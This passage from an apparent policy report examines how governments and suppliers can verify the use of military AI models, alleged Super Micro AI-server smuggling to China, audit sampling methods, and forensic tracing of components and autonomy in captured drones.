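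Both sides could be right, because Ramasamy was mainly describing a model already in service, while the government was also worried about what Anthropic might do before delivery. The Pentagon can record the hash of the version it accepts and reject any other, which would prevent an unnoticed change during an operation. But a hash can't reveal a behaviour that was already in the model. The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain tasks, which builds the refusals into the weights and enforces some of the supplier's policy without it seeing any prompts. The Pentagon would have to test for such refusals before deployment.

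If Ramasamy's description is accurate, Anthropic has no direct way to detect a breach of its terms on a classified network. In February 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that US forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partner Palantir in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would have to ask Palantir or the Pentagon how Claude was used.

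A supplier that learned of a breach might still be unable to stop it. Google's classified agreement reportedly says its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to the same report, the agreement gives Google no veto over lawful government operations. Google could complain or decline to renew, but secrecy clauses might prevent it from publicly explaining why.

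The military can keep its own log of prompts and outputs. *Drawing the Line* calls for rules on which tasks require a log, which changes to safety settings staff must register, and which uses need an independent audit. An auditor with a security clearance could inspect the log without showing it to the supplier. However, the log may not exist, given the gaps in activity reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020.

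## Criminal cases over AI servers that had passed audits

An AI server can work without contacting its maker, so the maker can't cut it off the way SpaceX cut off terminals in Ukraine. The maker usually has to send someone to check whether a customer still has its servers. In August 2025, the compliance team of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, inspected a customer in Southeast Asia and recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses. US prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team counted non-working replicas.

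### The alleged scheme

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment identifies the customer only as Company-1.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use, and false documents named Company-1 as the end user. According to prosecutors, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although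 nobody had a licence to export them there.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Messages from the indictment suggest the rush was to beat new export restrictions due to start on 13 May. In January, Liaw had texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

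Company-1 spent $99.7 million in the 2024 financial year, according to Super Micro's sales figures, which made it the 11th-largest customer, so about $2.4 billion of its orders came later. Super Micro's compliance team noticed the rapid growth, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, and arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro auditor to carry out the first audit in late 2024.

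The August 2025 audit was meant to be stricter. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged* the allegation that Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers to one of the auditors, who was away at entertainment paid for by Company-1. If that is right, the count of 2,107 depended at least partly on pictures from Sun, who had arranged the display. Sun texted the figure to Liaw, who replied "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

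In December the Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, an on-site check that the approved buyer still has the exported goods. A recording from 18 December, the day before the visit, allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Some of the replicas had already been on display in August. During the inspection Sun allegedly called himself "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed it.

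### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three.

By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that he took part in the conspiracies. News reports attribute the replicas, the hair dryer and the false name to the indictment, not to his plea. He may have admitted some or all of these details in court, but the plea alone doesn't establish each one. It also doesn't establish that Liaw was involved, which prosecutors still have to prove.

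Sun may provide some of that evidence. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027 and Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September, so Sun may testify before he knows his own sentence. Liaw's lawyers could argue that this gives Sun a reason to please the prosecutors, which would make the messages and the video more important. EconoTimes says Sun signed the agreement on 12 November, but *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) dates it to September, which fits the October plea better.

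A new version of the indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026, added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who allegedly financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments to China. Prosecutors also say that he owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, among the companies for which the defendants allegedly diverted servers. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

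The new indictment describes another way to hide an end user. Liaw allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed in Singapore. A check on the buyer named in the order would have led to Japan, while the servers went to Megaspeed and, prosecutors say, on to China. Megaspeed may not be the Company-1 of the March indictment, so the evidence about the staged warehouses may not apply to it.

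| Person or company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Chang | Faces charges; still at large |
| Shao | Faces charges; a fugitive |
| Super Micro | Not a defendant |

The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) confirms that Liaw was awaiting trial and Chang was at large when prosecutors announced the new charges. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part.

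### Records that agreed because the same people had falsified them

If the allegations are true, an auditor could have compared five kinds of evidence and found no contradiction.

| Evidence | What it appeared to show | Who allegedly falsified it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and end-user documents | Company-1 would use the servers itself | The defendants and Company-1's executives |
| Leases | Company-1 had room to run them | Chang, with others |
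| Serial-number stickers | The servers were still in the warehouse | Sun and another broker |
| Photographs and videos | The August count was genuine | Sun |
| Answers to the Commerce officer | A law firm's employee could vouch for the stock | Sun |

As with the *Otterloo* papers, these agreed with one another because one group had prepared them all. The stickers were particularly convincing because a sticker peeled from a genuine box carries a genuine number, which matches the manufacturer's register whatever the sticker is attached to.

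The evidence that prosecutors quote against the scheme came from records not made for auditors. Surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, and in encrypted messages the defendants discussed quantities, Chinese delivery addresses and ways to deceive the compliance team. Encryption protects a message in transit between phones, but investigators can still read it if they obtain one of the phones or a participant cooperates.

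What first made investigators suspicious is not publicly known. The video may have exposed the scheme, or investigators may have found the video after they already suspected Company-1. The Commerce Department may have decided to inspect in December because of an earlier suspicion, but officials also make such visits as a routine precaution.

Other independent records could have raised suspicion sooner. An auditor could have telephoned the owners of the data centres named in the leases. Electricity bills for any servers that Company-1 claimed to be running would have been hard to fake without the power company's help. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts, while a warehouse of replicas would need power only for lighting. Servers still in their boxes were also a clue, because a company that buys scarce AI servers earns nothing from them until they are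 running.

Super Micro's record of the holds might have been the most useful, because it could show who asked the compliance team to release each shipment and what reason they gave. If a senior sales executive repeatedly asked for one customer's orders to be released, those requests would deserve attention even if every document about that customer was in order. But someone outside the sales department, such as an independent director, would have to see the requests, and Liaw himself was on the board.

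The Commerce Department could also have compared the two inspections if the August auditors had fixed a numbered seal to every unit and given the department a list matching seals with serial numbers. When the same replicas reappeared in December with different stickers, the officer would have found seals listed under other serial numbers. This would have worked only if the auditors had visited in person and kept control of the seals.

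### What 30 working tests would have found

An inspector doesn't need to switch on every server. Suppose 10 per cent of a large stock is fake. Each server chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of being real, so the chance that 30 servers are all real is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The inspector's chance of picking at least one fake is therefore

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The table gives the same calculation for other shares and sample sizes.

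| Share of fakes | 10 tests | 30 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that a fake always fails the test. A replica with the right sticker passes a label count, so the chance of detecting it that way is zero at any sample size. The August team could not have detected the fraud by counting labels, even on all 2,107 units. If every unit in the warehouses was a replica, as the prosecutors' account implies, switching on any one of them would have revealed the fraud.

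The test should use remote attestation, because a smuggler could pass a simple startup check by borrowing 30 genuine servers of the same model for the day and putting the right stickers on them. Attestation would reveal that the borrowed servers' keys belong to other serial numbers. The inspector should also disconnect each server from the network so that it can't forward the attestation request to another machine.

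The inspector must also choose which servers to check. Suppose a smuggler keeps 200 real servers near the warehouse door and 1,907 replicas behind them. If the staff choose which 30 boxes to bring out, all 30 will pass. The inspector should draw 30 serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's register, reveal them on arrival and wait while the staff find those boxes. If the customer can't find one, or needs a day to do so, the inspector has reason to look further.

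A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because genuine servers can break. If 2 per cent of genuine servers arrived broken, an inspector who tested 30 would have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't start. Opening the servers that fail should usually show whether they are genuine, because a replica would need convincing copies of the chips and circuit boards that a broken server still contains.

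If all 30 pass, the inspector can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 10 per cent are fake. In a stock of 2,107, up to about 200 servers could still be missing. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent, or about 21 servers, would take nearly 300 tests. If one test took half an hour, including unpacking, that would be 150 hours of work instead of 15. A regulator might reasonably limit most sites to 30 tests and save the longer inspection for customers it already has reason to doubt.

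### Other cases, by the record that failed

Other prosecutions involve different weak points. The descriptions in the table are allegations.

| Case | What happened | Record that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keelung, Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 of 130 servers went to China | The record of where the servers were |
| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers went to China through third countries | The export paperwork |
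| Tampa, Florida | A supposed property firm bought chips bound for China | The identity of the buyer |
| Houston, Texas | A warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand | The description of the goods |

Prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Of the 130 servers listed, 74 were missing. Diversion on that scale is easy to detect if an inspector can get in. Assuming the other 56 servers were where they belonged, an inspector who picked five at random from the list would have had about a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. Even counting labels would have revealed the shortfall, unless someone had replaced the missing servers with replicas.

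In the California case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on 1 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) quotes a prosecutor as saying that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said that he had sold the technology to the Chinese government. In such a case, inspectors checking the paperwork at the American port may find nothing wrong, because the declared destination is real and the shipment does go there first. Comparing the paperwork with the third country's customs records should show whether the same goods left again.

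Prosecutors in the Tampa case said the buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. A seller could have noticed something odd without any technology, by asking why an estate agent needed AI chips. In the Houston case the boxes allegedly carried the name SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist. A customs officer who searched for the name might have become suspicious, and one who opened a box and examined the chips could have identified them.

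The five US prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, including the one over Super Micro's servers, involve 14 defendants. They have led to guilty pleas and judgments, but in one case a court excluded key evidence.

These cases do not show how common smuggling is, because prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators discovered. Those schemes are probably not typical. Staging the Super Micro warehouses allegedly took about 100 workers, any of whom could have reported it, and the organisers left a long record of messages. A group of five people who moved 20 servers and wrote nothing down would be much harder to catch.

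### How the checks changed in 2026

Super Micro appointed a new acting head of compliance, DeAnna Luna, the day after prosecutors announced the charges. Its independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate, and Luna and the company's general counsel began a separate review of its export controls. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, writes that Luna reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive, but that the findings of both inquiries will go directly to the independent directors. This matters because a senior executive allegedly overruled the compliance team the last time it raised doubts.

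The company's history gives reason for caution about reviews. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and it set up an in-house export control programme. In 2024 a board member examined 11 export transactions that the company's departing auditor had singled out. According to Gerut, the board member found no evidence of attempts to get round the rules, although the alleged scheme was already under way. The 11 transactions may not have included any with Company-1, but if they did and the review relied on documents, she would have seen the same false end-user records as everyone else.

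Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes during a site visit. Nvidia put the company on its no-ship list in July 2025, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia treated the refusal as a failed inspection, without needing to prove what was in the boxes. This is the right rule, since an honest customer loses little by opening a box.

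Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's ban on the company, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell the finished servers to companies such as Megaspeed, so its no-ship list works only if those makers and their distributors enforce it too. Some of the imports might have been orders that a supplier had accepted before the ban.

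Huang told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". A supplier can reduce this difficulty by requiring each seller in the chain to report the buyer's name and the serial numbers of the products sold. Nvidia could then check those reports against its repair and update logs. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. The post may give compliance staff more authority, but doesn't by itself give them more records. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to detect diversion.

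In November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*), which means that sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled American goods. The government had begun investigating Megaspeed two and a half years earlier, in May 2024. Because a listing applies to named companies, a smuggler can respond by setting up a new one.

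In a broader change, the department announced on 16 November that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule is meant to close a gap illustrated by a Los Angeles case. The shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and their paperwork appeared valid when they left because, prosecutors say, neither destination required a licence at the time. Exporters must now apply first, so officials can question the buyer before the goods are abroad.

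The exemption for American buyers may make front companies in the United States more valuable to smugglers, depending on how carefully officials check who controls them. Officials who review licence applications will also often be reading documents that the buyer supplied. Company-1's orders, end-user statements and leases might have looked as convincing in an application as they did to Super Micro. The department could make the new rule more effective by making access a condition of each licence, so that its officers may choose servers from the register, unpack them and switch them on.

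## Evidence from captured drones

Investigators who find a diverted component in a crashed drone can take it apart without the buyer's permission, whereas inspectors need the owner's permission to enter a warehouse or data centre. In July 2023 a team from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined the remains of two drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. The team compared their design and main components with those of Iranian Shahed-136 drones it had seen before, and concluded that Russia had begun making its own version of the Shahed-136.

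### What investigators can recover

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Component markings | The maker and model, and sometimes a serial number, batch or week of manufacture |
| Firmware | The version, and whether it differs from the maker's release |
| Flight logs | Times, positions and altitudes |
| Images and video | Where the drone flew and what its camera saw |
| Stored settings | The planned route, the take-off point and sometimes an account name |

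Investigators can check the records from a captured drone against one another. If the log gives a take-off point in a forest but the first video frame shows a car park, one of them is wrong.

An examiner should copy the memory before switching the drone on, because startup may overwrite old entries. The army that recovered the drone usually has a stake in the findings, so it should also hash the copy and give the hash to an outsider. Roder, Choo and Le-Khac (2018) warned in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process* that general guidelines for digital evidence might not entirely suit drones. INTERPOL has since written a framework for the police and laboratories that handle them.

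### Tracing a component to its last known buyer

CAR's investigators photograph each component where they find it in the weapon and enter its markings in a database. They then ask the manufacturer to whom it sold the component, ask that buyer the same question, and continue for as long as companies answer. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (CAR and Hayes, 2025) reports that CAR sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

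A serial number works best for tracing a component because it identifies a single item. Many cheap components carry only a batch code, which may cover thousands of items that went to several customers.

In 2023 CAR found a Japanese-made component in the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. United Nations investigators had seen the same component model in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, CAR established that the components belonged to one production batch, which went to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The supposed end user was an electronics firm in China.

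The published trail stops there. The Chinese firm may have resold the components or never received them, as happened with the Panamanian police in the *Otterloo* case. The Hong Kong company is now under sanctions, but it wasn't in 2017, so a seller who checked the sanctions lists then would not have found it.

Combining several traces can reveal more than a single trace does. CAR traced European components from three North Korean missiles to the same distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's reported customers for the components in the missile CAR examined in March 2024 were three Chinese wholesalers. One had taken part in China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009. Another was also a customer for the components in the two missiles that CAR examined that September.

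CAR's traces across hundreds of supply chains have led to a handful of large distributors. It is sensible to tighten checks at these distributors, but one that handles 40 per cent of a component's sales should appear in about 40 per cent of traces even if it is no more careless than its competitors. Investigators would need total sales figures to find the distributors that appear more often than expected for their share of sales.

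The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* (2026) describes a newer part, a motion sensor made in 2024 by the Austrian company ams-OSRAM. Ukrainian military intelligence found it while dismantling a Russian Shahed-type drone that had failed to explode in 2025. ams-OSRAM said the sensor had gone to Hong Kong in July 2024 and then to a Chinese company that it regarded as the end user. ams-OSRAM's contracts prohibited military use.

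Leaked Russian customs records listed no ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so the journalists thought the sensor had probably entered Russia inside the Chinese-made servo drive in which Ukraine found it. A customs officer looking for shipments of Austrian sensors would have missed one imported this way.

CAR's 2025 traces covered ordinary electronics, not AI processors, which have since become common in Russian weapons. Many of these weapons contain Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, markings on a Jetson Orin from one missile showed that its processor was packaged in October 2025. The date rules out stock from before the sanctions but doesn't identify a buyer.

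Nvidia confirmed from reporters' photographs that modules from two drones used against the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia were Jetson Orins (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The company said it doesn't sell the product in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. To trace a module, an investigator would therefore need Nvidia's sales record for its serial number and then the records of each reseller that handled it, some of whom may sell single units online to anyone with a bank card.

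### Recognising modified firmware

To find out whether someone has changed a drone's firmware, an examiner compares it with the manufacturer's release. Comparing hashes is more reliable than comparing version numbers, because whoever changed the firmware may have left the version number alone. However, a damaged copy would also cause a hash mismatch.

The drone's behaviour can then help show what changed. If the official firmware blocks takeoff near airports but the captured drone's log records a flight from a runway, the examiner can test an unmodified drone of the same model under the same conditions to see whether it also takes off. If two drones captured from different units contain identical unofficial firmware, the firmware probably came from the same source.

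Russian groups have distributed modified firmware for small commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The drones' users wanted the changes, so the modification is illicit only because DJI did not permit it. According to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024), one Russian project's software let operators control a drone from a computer instead of the handheld controller, set up new control panels and send video to a command post. The project's servers also supported a "friend-or-foe" system, which helps troops tell their own drones from the enemy's.

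One modified version, called 1001, became known largely because its developers publicised it on Telegram. They claimed to have installed it on more than 90,000 DJI Mavic drones by August 2024, or about 7,500 a month. DroneXL (2024) reports that Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, doubted the figures, and nobody could check them independently. Captured drones would offer a partial check. If Ukraine examined 200 captured Mavics and found the firmware on 150, that would suggest it was common, but estimating the total number of installations would require knowing how many Mavics Russia had.

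In July 2025 hackers broke into the servers that distributed the drone firmware, put false messages on operators' terminals and shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The firmware's developers told operators to disconnect their terminals and called the risk of hidden code "extremely low". An analysis on a Tufts University site adds that the developers later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Drone crews had to take the developers' word for this, but they could have checked for changes themselves if the developers had lodged a hash of each release with someone outside the group.

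### Whether a person chose the target

Examiners may also be able to tell whether a weapon chose its own target, as Zachary Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta argue in *Sherlock Drone*, an article in the RUSI Journal. Kallenborn (2025) draws on that article in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. He wants arms control to rely less on watching production and more on examining weapons during and after use. Such examinations don't require cooperation from the army that launched the weapon, unlike the sealed engagement records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

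An examiner would first look for a control link. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone seems unable to receive remote commands. On its own, this is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either. The examiner would also have to rule out a fibre-optic cable and a satellite terminal, such as the Starlink terminals Russia put on some drones.

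A specialised AI chip shows that a drone could have run demanding image-recognition software, but not who chose the target, since the same chip can keep a drone locked on a vehicle that an operator has selected. Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence against autonomy. That is reasonable for a drone that must recognise trucks in video, but an ordinary processor can handle simpler methods, such as steering towards a heat source.

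Kallenborn's other two clues, reaction speed and the number of drones per operator, resemble the signs that Altmann suggested for choosing which attacks to investigate. Someone has to record both clues during the attack, with a camera or radar. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something simple, so if a drone turns towards a vehicle within a twentieth of a second of its arrival, a remote operator probably didn't make the decision.

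However, large numbers of drones can be misleading. Kallenborn points out that drones on pre-programmed GPS routes would look much the same, and arms-control advocates have shown little concern about that kind of autonomy. Drones that change their behaviour together when something unexpected happens are more revealing.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over such evidence concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In spring 2020, forces loyal to Libya's Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of rival general Khalifa Haftar. Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) reported to the UN Security Council in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops and their supply convoys. They called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator,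 in a passage that the ICRC reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The passage is less definite than many headlines about it. It attributes the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other munitions, and doesn't identify which of them hit a particular convoy. That a weapon was programmed to attack without a connection also doesn't show that it did so on a particular day. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) notes that it wasn't clear whether the attack killed anyone.

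Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied the account. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he says the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. But Kallenborn reports that Demir also acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that it was unclear who had deployed the drones. If a Libyan crew launched them, Turkish procedures wouldn't show whether the account was true.

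Investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2 in Libya, which shows the weapon was there. The Zaporizhzhia drones left much better evidence. On 6 July 2026 one of them flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The table compares the UN passage with the accounts by Kramer and Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

| Clue | Libya, 2020 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | The panel says the weapon didn't need one | No antennas, and no radio signals from the group |
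| AI chip | Not mentioned | Jetson Orin |
| Reaction speed | Not given | Not given |
| Drones per operator | Not given | About six drones; number of operators unknown |
| Software | Said to allow attack without a link | Officials say they read the types of target it could recognise |

A control link on a captured Kargu-2 would be little evidence that an operator directed its attack if the drone can either be flown by an operator or set to attack on its own. The examiner would need a flight log showing whether the link was working when the drone attacked, and which mode the operator had selected.

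The clues from Zaporizhzhia are convincing mainly in combination. The missing antennas could mean that the drones flew to fixed coordinates, and the Jetson could have been used only to compare the ground below with the stored terrain images that investigators also found. But software that recognises propane tanks would have little purpose on a drone that only flew to coordinates, and without a radio link, no operator could have picked out a tank during the flight.

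According to the Ukrainian account, a person chose the petrol station before launch, and the drone was to select the exact target on arrival. Whether that would violate a treaty banning autonomous weapons depends on how the treaty defined a target. The description of the software also comes from Ukrainian officials, who showed reporters two unexploded drones. Meduza notes, however, that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the newspaper's report. Ukraine could strengthen its case by giving independent examiners a copy of the module's memory.

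CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* relies on similar clues for another Russian drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found AI computing hardware on intercepted V2Us but none of the communication parts an operator would need. The drones also appeared to select their own targets and coordinate as a group using visual markings. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, which seems an appropriate level of confidence.

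### Missing and misleading evidence

Manufacturers and smugglers can remove the markings needed to trace components. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that many markings in the Russian drones it examined had been deliberately damaged, and that experts could identify some parts only by forensic reconstruction. In CAR's sample of nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones, investigators could determine the brand of just over 1,400. CAR has also confirmed with manufacturers that some components were counterfeit, so the companies whose brands they carried have no record of selling them.

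Sales records may also have been discarded, or may be too general to help. CAR's discovery in 2023 came at least five years after the 2017 Hong Kong sale, so a company subject only to the US five-year rule could lawfully have discarded the record by then. The German chipmaker Infineon told DW that it makes about 30 billion chips a year and finds it hard to control their resale. When journalists asked about two of its transistors in a Russian drone, Infineon couldn't confirm even the year of manufacture from the information the journalists had.

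Encryption would have hidden the terrain images and the list of targets, which were the most important evidence in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators could still have seen the Jetson and that the antennas were missing. Kallenborn adds that sophisticated military drones may destroy themselves to prevent examination. Examiners also lack a reference copy of most military firmware, so they can't compare a captured version with the original as they can with a DJI drone.

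Ukraine had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons by early August 2026, according to TechRadar (2026). That is about 29 per weapon, whereas Ukrainian intelligence counted 294 in one Shahed-type drone from Russia's Alabuga factory. The average is probably so low because much of the wreckage was incomplete, unless the total counts each type of component only once.

The weapons that investigators recover may also differ from those they don't. CAR says its teams see only part of what Ukraine collects, and a drone that fails to explode is far easier to study than one that works. Suppose 10 per cent of a force's drones are autonomous, but these carry a self-destruct device that makes them half as likely as the others to be recovered in usable condition. Only about 5 per cent of the drones investigators examine would then be autonomous, and examining more wreckage wouldn't correct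 the error.
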